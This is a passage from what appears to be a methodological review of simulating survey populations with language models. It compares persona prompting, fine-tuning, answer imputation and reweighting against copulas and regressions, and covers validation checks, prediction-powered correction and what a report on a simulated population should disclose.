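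The main score, Tucker's congruence, measures whether simulated and human loadings follow the same pattern:

Σ(human loading × simulated loading) / √(Σ human loading² × Σ simulated loading²).

It equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. Like pattern correlation, it does not change if every loading is halved. Researchers usually interpret 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality.

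| Population | 20 statements left out of training | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no personality information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Persona prompt stating the five scores | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Small network using sentence embeddings, no language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Trained model, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Trained model, Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.99 | 0.98 |

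Training greatly improved the pattern of relationships, and the small network's poor result suggests that the language model's understanding of the new statements contributed to this improvement. The models reproduced the strength of the relationships less accurately. On the 20 statements left out of training, Qwen's average Cronbach's alpha was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for people. The error in the correlations between traits was 0.64 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama, at least three times the error between two halves of the human data, even though the simulated respondents' underlying scores had the same correlations as people's.

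The design is partly circular, as its authors acknowledge. Their factor analysis used all 50 statements, including the 20 they later tested, and they also used those 20 to choose which version of the model to keep. They therefore gave the simulated respondents questionnaires on four other subjects, including grit (persistence towards long-term goals). Grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.54 among Qwen's respondents and 0.56 among real people who had answered the same statements. But it also correlated with openness at 0.37 in the simulation, compared with 0.08 in people, so the model had linked desirable traits that are mostly unrelated in people.

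This population is not built from marginals, because the scores and the training both require linked responses. A copula fitted to the same 15,775 people should come close to the score for two halves of the human sample on the original 50 statements, which would make a language model unnecessary there. The trained model is useful for new statements, where there are no data to fit a copula to. Nobody has tested whether the approach works for political opinions, which have no equally well-established set of underlying traits.

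### Some of each person's real answers

If the builder has some of each person's survey answers, the model can use them to fill in the rest. The known answers vary even among people with the same demographic traits, so they can create dependence between answers within a cell.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Each prompt contained a person's demographic profile, their answers to 28 questions, and 14 new questions with the share of the population giving each answer. The new questions were related to the known ones. For example, the model was given a person's level of trust in some institutions before predicting their trust in political parties.

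| Method | Exact matches | Spread of answers relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | |
| Regression on demographic traits | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest on traits and the 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

Ku and colleagues stress that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without training on this population. But always giving the most common answer, which the model could read off the shares in its prompt, scores 46.6%. The best language model beat that baseline by 5.5 points, and the random forest beat it by 11.7. The gap between the language models and the random forest was largest on a scale from independence to unification with China, where the three language models averaged 23% and the random forest reached 56%.

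Answers from gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 were more spread out than the random forest's, which Ku and colleagues consider an advantage for simulating populations. But a random forest normally returns its most probable answer, and a builder could restore much of the spread by sampling from its predicted probabilities instead. Ku and colleagues scored each question separately, so their results do not show whether the predicted answers were realistically correlated across questions.

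#### Filling in answers by similarity of wording

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) examined how the completed answers varied together. The study used 22 questions about automated cars, answered by 500 people, and 21 about light electric vehicles, answered by 426. For each person, the researchers kept a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers and had three language models predict the rest.

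Their baseline uses only similarity of wording and has no information about which answers real people tend to give together. It combines each statement with each possible response to form a sentence, and represents that sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers. For a missing answer, it picks the option whose sentence is most similar to one of the person's known answers.

The table shows the distance between the covariance matrices of the completed and the original data, where lower is better.

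| Method | Automated cars, 20% known | Automated cars, 50% known | Light electric vehicles, 20% known | Light electric vehicles, 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.50 | 3.16 | 5.68 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.86 | 3.58 | 6.63 | 3.31 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 5.31 | 3.94 | 5.39 | 2.49 |
| Similar wording, Gemini embeddings | 11.71 | 5.14 | 5.00 | 2.49 |
| Similar wording, SBERT embeddings | 14.42 | 6.38 | 11.26 | 4.26 |

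On automated cars, the language models reproduced the covariances much better than the baseline. On light electric vehicles, the baseline with Gemini embeddings matched or beat the best language model. The data on automated cars are public and the data on light electric vehicles are not, so Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have seen the automated-car survey, or others like it, in training. Automated cars are also more widely studied. A builder who tests a model on a well-known public survey could therefore overestimate how well it will do on a new one.

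Scores improve with the share of known answers partly because the completed data still contain those answers. When 80% of a person's 22 answers are known, about two-thirds of the question pairs consist of two real answers, and only 3% consist of two generated ones. When 20% are known, these proportions are reversed.

This method fills in missing answers in a survey of real people, so it needs a human respondent for every simulated one and does not build a population from marginals. A copula can also fill in missing answers, by drawing them from their distribution given the known ones, and fitting it does not require complete questionnaires. If each of 500 people answers a random half of 22 questions, about 119 will have answered both questions in any pair, enough to estimate a correlation with a standard error of about 0.09. If each answers a random 20%, only about 13 will have answered both,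 and the estimates would be nearly useless.

The random forest in the Taiwanese study used other people's linked answers and beat every language model, as did the regression that Wang and colleagues fitted to other respondents' answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl did not include a method of this kind. A language model has the best chance of outperforming these methods on a question that none of the real respondents has answered.

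Complete answers from other people are no substitute, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found when they added three employees' questionnaires to the prompt.

### Training on complete questionnaires

Huang and colleagues use linked responses to teach a model which answers occur together, then correct the share of people giving each answer in a separate step. Their method has three stages.

1. They tune one model on single questions and use it to predict the answer shares in each cell.
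2. They tune a second model on complete questionnaires. It sees a respondent's earlier answers before predicting the next, and the order of the questions changes at random. The model then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each person in the target population.
3. They reweight these candidate questionnaires until their shares match the first model's predictions, and draw the final respondents from the weighted pool.

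The third stage, marginal-constrained joint projection, chooses the distribution Q that is closest to the candidates' distribution P among those with the required shares. "Closest" means the smallest KL(Q‖P). The solution multiplies the probability of each complete questionnaire by one factor for every answer in it:

Q(y) ∝ P(y) · w₁(y₁) · w₂(y₂) · … · wₘ(yₘ).

Iterative proportional fitting finds the factors. A larger pool of candidates makes the shares easier to match. The largest error in matching a target share fell from 20 percentage points with one candidate per person to about 0.1 points with 16.

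#### Two sources of error

The required shares are themselves predictions, so they can be wrong. Let T be the human joint distribution, Q_t the candidates reweighted to the true shares, and Q_a the candidates reweighted to the predicted shares. If the candidates include every combination that occurs among people, then

KL(T‖Q_a) = KL(T‖Q_t) + KL(Q_t‖Q_a).

The first term is the error in how answers combine, and the second is the error from wrong shares. The identity holds because log(Q_t/Q_a) is a sum of terms that each involve one answer. Its average therefore depends only on the shares, which are the same for T and Q_t.

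In the two-party population, 60% say yes to the first question, 50% to the second and 42% to both. Suppose 40% of the candidates say yes to both questions, 40% to neither and 10% to each question alone. Their answers are then too closely connected, and 50% say yes to the first question instead of 60%.

| Share saying yes to the first question | Error in combinations (bits) | Error from wrong shares (bits) | Total (bits) |
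|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, no reweighting | | | 0.0534 |
| Reweighted to 60%, the true share | 0.0084 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Reweighted to 65% | 0.0084 | 0.0113 | 0.0197 |
| Reweighted to 70% | 0.0084 | 0.0456 | 0.0540 |

Reweighting helps even when the predicted share is 5 points too high. At 10 points too high, it is slightly worse than doing nothing.

#### Results

Huang and colleagues ran 12 comparisons, testing two models on two surveys with new questions, new countries or both. The full method had the lowest error in Cronbach's alpha and in combinations of answers in all 12. Its error in alpha was at most 0.08, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for sequential tuning alone. Its answer shares were about as accurate as those from single-question tuning.

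Results for Qwen on new questions about personal values show what each stage contributes. The errors in shares and combinations are Jensen–Shannon divergences.

| Method | Error in alpha | Error in shares | Error in combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-question tuning | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Complete questionnaires, before reweighting | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Reweighted to predicted shares | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
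| Two samples of real people | 0.007 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |

Training on complete questionnaires produced nearly all the improvement in alpha, and reweighting made the combinations somewhat more accurate. The remaining error in alpha was about eleven times the error between two human samples.

Much of the remaining error in combinations came from the predicted shares. When Huang and colleagues used shares derived from the test respondents' own answers, the error in combinations fell from 0.022 to 0.002. This is a best case, because the same people supplied the shares and the scores, and most combinations here involve only two questions. Still, the result is encouraging for builders with accurate crosstabs for the target questions, who could skip the first stage and reweight to the published figures.

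The second stage may not need many respondents. The researchers repeated the experiment with training data from 1,000 people instead of 28,268.

| Method, 1,000 training respondents | Error in alpha | Error in shares | Error in combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.494 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Single-question tuning | 0.406 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| Full method | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.022 |

The errors in alpha and combinations were about the same as with the full training data, while the error in shares more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test samples, but it suggests that a small linked sample could supply the dependence between answers while a large published topline supplies the shares.

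A population made this way takes its dependence between answers from linked responses, so it is calibrated to marginals rather than built from them. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a copula. For new questions, there would have been no data to fit a copula, because the researchers held out 12 of the 21 questions about values for the test. For new countries, the model was trained on the same questions in other countries, so a copula fitted to those countries and adjusted to the new countries' shares would have been a fair comparison.

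It might well have done better, since copulas matched or beat every language model in the Lithuanian audit and in Kumagae and Kaneko's tests. But those language models were not trained on the surveys, so the results do not show how a copula would compare with a tuned language model.

### Better individual predictions, worse shares

With individual answers available, a builder may be tempted to choose whichever prompt predicts them best. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, show that this can make the answer shares worse. (This is Yi-Wei Huang, not the author of the three-stage method.)

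Three models used six demographic and political traits to predict two opinions about vaccines for 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey. One prompt described the person in casual sentences, and another listed the traits in a formal survey record. Other versions moved party identification to the start or middle of the profile.

The table shows the effect of the formal prompt on predictions of confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Agreement is weighted kappa, which penalises larger misses more heavily. Distance measures how far the predicted answer shares are from the real ones, in points on a three-point scale.

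| Model | Distance from real shares |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.074 closer |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.088 closer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.038 further away |

Claude's agreement with individuals rose by 0.078 even though its shares became less accurate. The loss of accuracy was small compared with Claude's original distance of 0.37, but a similar loss (0.036) remained when Huang and Lee averaged over the three positions of party identification, and it also appeared with two other formal wordings. A follow-up experiment suggests that the list format accounted for most of the gain in agreement, while the formal wording moved Claude's shares away from the real ones.

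Higher agreement does not always mean smaller errors, either. Weighted kappa equals

1 − mean squared error / (variance of predictions + variance of real answers + squared difference between their averages).

Suppose real answers have a standard deviation of 1, predictions have the right average, and the two correlate at 0.4. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.85 and kappa is 0.32. If it is 1, the mean squared error rises to 1.20, but kappa also rises to 0.40. Of the 23 increases in kappa that Huang and Lee found, eight came with a larger mean squared error.

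Agreement and the distance between shares each measure one question at a time, so a builder choosing among prompts also has to compare correlations and reliability, using people whose answers did not influence the choice.

### Choosing a method by the data available

The last column of this table is the alternative a builder should try before relying on a language model.

| Data available | Method with a language model | Built from marginals? | Alternative without a language model |
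|---|---|---|---|
| Toplines or party crosstabs | Latent-Predisposition Personas, calibrated to the tables | Yes, apart from settings tuned on another survey | Independent draws from the tables |
| People's trait scores and linked answers to some questions about those traits | Model trained to answer from the scores | No | Copula for the questions people answered, none for new questions |
| Part of each person's questionnaire | Model that fills in the missing answers | No | Regression or copula, if enough people answered each pair of questions |
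| Linked answers to related questions, and shares for the new ones | Model trained on complete questionnaires, reweighted to the known shares | Only the shares | None for the new questions |
| Linked answers to the same questions from an earlier survey or another country, and current shares | Model trained on complete questionnaires, reweighted to the current shares | Only the shares | Copula adjusted to the current shares, or the earlier respondents reweighted |
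| Linked answers to the same questions from the target population | Usually unnecessary | No | The real responses, or a copula fitted to them |

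## Deciding what the simulated population can be used for

None of the language-model methods described so far matches a second human sample on every check, but few uses require that. Estimating support for one policy depends only on the answer shares for one question, while dividing voters into types depends on each respondent's full set of answers. The builder therefore has to choose a use before deciding which checks matter.

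In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) organise validation around the intended use and separate three properties. Predictive validity is how closely the simulated answers match those of the particular people behind the personas. Distributional validity is how closely the average, spread and shape of the simulated answers match those of the real ones. Substantive validity is whether an analysis, such as a comparison of age groups, gives the same result with simulated answers as with real ones. They do not combine the three into one score, because strength in one property cannot make up for weakness in another that the intended use requires.

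They tested four models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI. Each persona included a real respondent's occupation, political interest, trust in institutions and other details, but not their views on AI. The table shows results for general attitudes toward AI, measured as the average of five answers on a 1-to-4 scale. The random forest learned from other respondents' answers.

| Source of answers | Correlation with the same person's real score | Standard deviation relative to people | Error in the average |
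|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | −0.18 |

Of the four language models, Claude is the best choice for filling gaps in real people's questionnaires, and GPT-4.1 mini for studying the range of opinion. Grok's excess spread may come from answers that correlate too strongly with each other, since stronger correlation widens the spread of their average.

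Several models also put age and education groups in roughly the right order on general attitudes. They did worse on workplace uses of AI, such as automated dismissal, where all four models' averages were 0.26 to 0.69 points too low.

These comparisons relate simulated answers to real background traits. Analyses that relate simulated answers to one another depend on more of the joint distribution.

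| Use | What it depends on | Check to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Answer shares for one question | Error in shares |
| Crosstab | Answer shares within each group | Gap between those groups and spread within them |
| Average effect of an experiment | Difference in average answers between conditions | Predicted effects compared with those in human experiments |
| Regression | Correlations among all the variables in it | Pattern and strength of person-level correlations |
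| Scale or mediation analysis | Correlations within and between scales | Cronbach's alpha, person-level correlations, and indirect effects that are absent in people |
| Segmentation | Complete combinations of answers | Coverage gap, off-support ratio and energy distance |
| Interacting agents | Complete combinations, and how opinions change | The segmentation checks, test-retest reliability and responses to persuasion |

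### Toplines, crosstabs and average effects

Reproducing a topline that was used to calibrate the population tells the builder nothing new, so simulated toplines are useful only for questions without human answers. Verasight's *Did Synthetic “Polls” Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test run five weeks before the election, when the results could not have been available to any model. The company's researchers used GPT-6 Sol to predict the votes of 1,000 personas in each of 14 states.

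The simulation's predicted margins between the two parties had a typical error (RMSE) of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Both leaned too Republican, by 5.7 and 3.8 points respectively. Without these leans, the typical errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so the simulation's larger lean accounts for roughly half of the difference. The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right but understated their size. Its crosstabs could therefore suggest which groups favoured a candidate more, but not by how much. Verasight sells human surveys and the test covered only 14 races, but the researchers fixed their predictions before the election.

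Predicting an experiment's average effect is less demanding, because the simulation does not need to reproduce how one person's answers fit together. The effect is the average answer of people who saw the treatment minus the average answer of those who did not, so an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4's predictions on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for 476 effects. In the final study, the correlation remained high for experiments that were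 still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization does not explain the result. In 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The predictions systematically overstated effect sizes, which can happen even when the correlation is high. They are therefore better suited to ranking treatments than to estimating how large each effect would be.

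Differences in an effect between groups are harder to predict, because they depend on a crosstab within each condition. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects from 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

### Regressions, scales and mediation

Regressions on simulated answers can be wrong even when the share of people giving each answer is accurate. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated answers matched some aggregate results but produced different regression relationships. A user who relies on such regressions could make poor predictions about real people, as the Lithuanian audit shows. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained regressions on simulated employees to predict work performance from attitudes towards change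 and engagement with work. These regressions had an average R² of −0.14 on real employees, compared with 0.28 for one trained on people.

The models varied widely around the average. Twenty of the 37 had a negative R², but four matched the human figure. Overall similarity scores were little help in identifying those four. MiniMax M3 had the highest similarity score but an R² of −0.24.

A negative R² does not necessarily mean that the simulated relationships are wrong. Suppose a regression has the right slopes but its predictions are all too high or too low by b standard deviations. Its R² is then

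0.28 − b²,

which equals −0.14 when b is 0.65. With the right average, slopes 2.2 times too steep would have the same effect. A few real answers can correct the average, but correcting the slopes requires linked responses, so a builder should measure the two errors separately.

Nearly all the models got the direction of the main mediation result right. Among real employees, attitudes towards change had an indirect effect of 0.16 on performance through engagement. The effect was positive for 36 of the 37 models, but its median size was 0.42. Direction alone is weak evidence, though, because the simulated data also contained the false indirect effects described earlier. On the seven paths tested, the typical model produced two, and GPT-5.4 mini produced six. (With 263 employees, the human data could not rule out very small effects on those paths.)

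Simulated answers can also mislead someone designing a questionnaire. Researchers often treat two scales as measuring the same thing if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, exceeds 0.85. In the simulated data, 67% of the pairs of related subscales exceeded this threshold, compared with 33% in the data from people. A designer relying on the simulation might merge scales that real employees distinguish.

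Tuning on complete questionnaires can make simulated data much more useful for this kind of analysis. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each of a person's answers about values from their other answers and background. When tested on real people, classifiers trained on simulated respondents from the three-stage method had an average prediction loss of 1.421, compared with 1.411 for those trained on human questionnaires. Assigning equal probability to all six options would give 1.79. The language model had not seen the target questions before, but it had been trained on thousands of linked responses to related questions.

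### Pricing, segmentation and interacting agents

Some decisions depend on a particular combination of answers. If F is how often a customer buys and W is 1 if the customer would pay a given price and 0 otherwise, then

demand per customer = average F × average W + Cov(F, W).

Suppose customers buy twice a month on average and 30% would pay the price. If purchase frequency and willingness to pay are unrelated, demand is 0.6 purchases per customer per month. If the people willing to pay buy only once a month, demand is 0.3, even though the same share of customers gives each survey answer in both cases.

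Huang and colleagues tested a decision of this kind with a survey about small treats, using 294 people for training and 97 for the final test. They used each method to simulate purchase frequency and the price of the last purchase, then set a price and a stock level from the results. The three-stage method earned the highest estimated profit at both unit costs tested. The untuned model led to the same price, 300 yuan, but predicted 1.197 purchases per customer each month, when the real figure was 0.317. At a unit cost of 150 yuan, stocking for that predicted demand would have lost about 84,000 yuan per 1,000 customers, while the right stock at the same price would have earned about 48,000.

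The three-stage method's lead over sequential tuning was small enough to be due to chance. The exercise also treated past spending as the most a person would pay, so it does not show how customers would react to a new price. A company with these data could skip the simulation and calculate demand from the 294 people's answers.

Segmentation groups people by all their answers at once. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of a Dutch panel from their backgrounds and earlier answers. They clustered the real people by their later answers, did the same with the twins, and compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

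On the panel's core questions, the average error in answer distributions was 0.30 for the best twins and 0.53 for a model that knew nothing about the respondents. This improvement had almost no effect on the clusters, for which the index was 0.000 in nine of the 12 combinations of model and persona type and no higher than 0.133 in the others.

The index measures whether the same individuals are grouped together, but a population built from marginals doesn't need to pass such a strict test. It should instead reproduce the size of each segment and the typical answers of its members. A builder should also cluster two human samples, because segments that differ between them are too unstable to use as a target.

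Simulations in which agents influence one another require the most from a simulated population. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes projects ranging from 25 agents in a virtual town to a million on simulated social media, where researchers studied polarisation and herd behaviour. Excess correlation between agents' beliefs can affect such results. If opinion is evenly divided on three yes-or-no questions and the answers are unrelated, 75% of randomly chosen pairs of people agree on some questions and disagree on others. If the answers are perfectly correlated, every pair agrees on all three or disagrees on all three, so the agents are polarised before they interact.

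Agents may not change their minds as people do, even if the starting population is correct. A builder could rerun a persuasion experiment like Coppock and Green's on the agents and check whether their opinions on related issues stay as stable as those of the real participants.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

A builder who can afford to survey some people can use their answers to correct a simulated estimate. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, combined prompting and fine-tuning with corrections of this kind, and found that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias. They used prediction-powered inference, which for an average takes the form

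corrected estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the surveyed people − average prediction for the simulated population).

The number λ controls how much weight the model's predictions receive. Suppose 55% of 200 surveyed people support a policy, and the model predicts 70% support among them and 68% in a large simulated population. With λ = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 55 − 0.5 × (70 − 68) = 54%. The model overstates support by 15 points, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the error is in both of the model's averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This requires that the surveyed people and the personas come from the same population, and that the builder did not tune the model on the surveyed people's answers.

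The gain depends on r, the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers. When the simulated population is much larger than the human sample, the best λ multiplies the effective sample size by

1 / (1 − r²).

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% by adding simulated responses to those of 100 people, making the 100 as informative as 114. By this formula, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, close to those in the Eurobarometer test. In another study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones added as much information as at most 1,275 more human decisions. If a persona explains 19% of the variation in people's answers, as Suchecki and Florès estimated, the gain cannot exceed 23%.

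The same method can correct a correlation if the surveyed people answered both questions. The model must then predict the product of the two answers (each taken as a difference from its average), which is much harder. If it predicts each answer with a correlation of 0.35 and the two answers are unrelated, its correlation with the product is only 0.35² = 0.12, and the gain is 1.5%. Nearly all the information about how answers combine therefore comes from the human data.

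The correction also improves only the estimate and does not change the simulated respondents. It is most useful when human answers are expensive and the builder needs only a few averages or effects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for choosing a correction method and dividing a budget between human data and model predictions.

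### Exploration and substitution

Without such a correction, a good match on past questions justifies only limited conclusions. Hullman and colleagues argue that validating a simulation on some human data and then trusting it elsewhere cannot provide the guarantees expected of research that tests a hypothesis. They distinguish this from using a simulation to explore and then testing the findings on people.

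A simulation may do well on validation questions because the model saw them in training. Even when most answers are correct, small errors can distort a result if they are related to the variables in the analysis. Suppose a model wrongly turns 10% of party A's members into supporters of a policy and 10% of party B's into opponents. If the parties are equal in size, 90% of individual answers and the overall level of support are correct, but the gap between the parties is off by 20 points. A researcher could rule out such errors only with the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

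A builder can still estimate a model's average error on a fixed list of questions. With a list of 200, the builder could choose 30 at random, ask people those questions, and use the model's error on them to estimate its average error on the other 170. This works even if the model has memorised some of the questions, because a memorised question is as likely to be chosen as any other. But the builder would not learn which of the 170 remaining answers are badly wrong.

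Advocates of replacing human respondents with simulated ones point to cases where human data are scarce or unobtainable, such as small minorities, people in the past, or questionnaires too long for anyone to finish, but nobody can check the results in those cases. Huang and colleagues, whose method produced some of the most realistic respondents described here, say that synthetic responses must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

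Exploration is easier to justify, since a later human study can catch the errors. Simulation lets a researcher try many question wordings or treatments cheaply and test only the most promising ones on people. Jia and colleagues recommend digital twins for early testing of survey questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider a detailed persona adequate for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but they recommend a statistical generator, such as a copula, for calculating how many participants a study needs.

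Exploration can still waste effort if the researcher keeps every idea that gives a significant result in the simulation. Hullman and colleagues report that, in Cui and colleagues' experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. If one idea in five works and both figures apply to the same model, about 20% of the ideas that pass the simulated test would work, the same share as before the test. Ranking ideas by predicted effect is more promising, given Ashokkumar and colleagues' results. A researcher should also test a few low-ranked ideas on people, because testing only the top-ranked ones would not show which good ideas the simulation ranked too low.

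### What to disclose

A report on a simulated population should give readers enough information to judge whether it suits their own use:

- The intended use, and the checks and passing scores that the builder chose for it in advance.
- Every human data source, its date, whether it contained linked responses, and whether the builder used it for prompts, training, tuning of settings, calibration or scoring.
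- The exact model version, the full persona and question texts, and the language.
- The number of people and questions in each request, the earlier answers visible to the model, and the order of questions and options.
- The temperature, the rule for turning probabilities into answers, and the number of failed or discarded responses.
- The calibration method, with shares, correlations and reliability before and after it.
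- Scores for the intended use, alongside those of a second human sample and of independent draws from the same tables.
- Whether the human answers used for scoring were public before the model's training data ended.
- The number of real people behind each estimate. A margin of error based on 10,000 simulated respondents reflects only the randomness of the simulation, not the model's bias.
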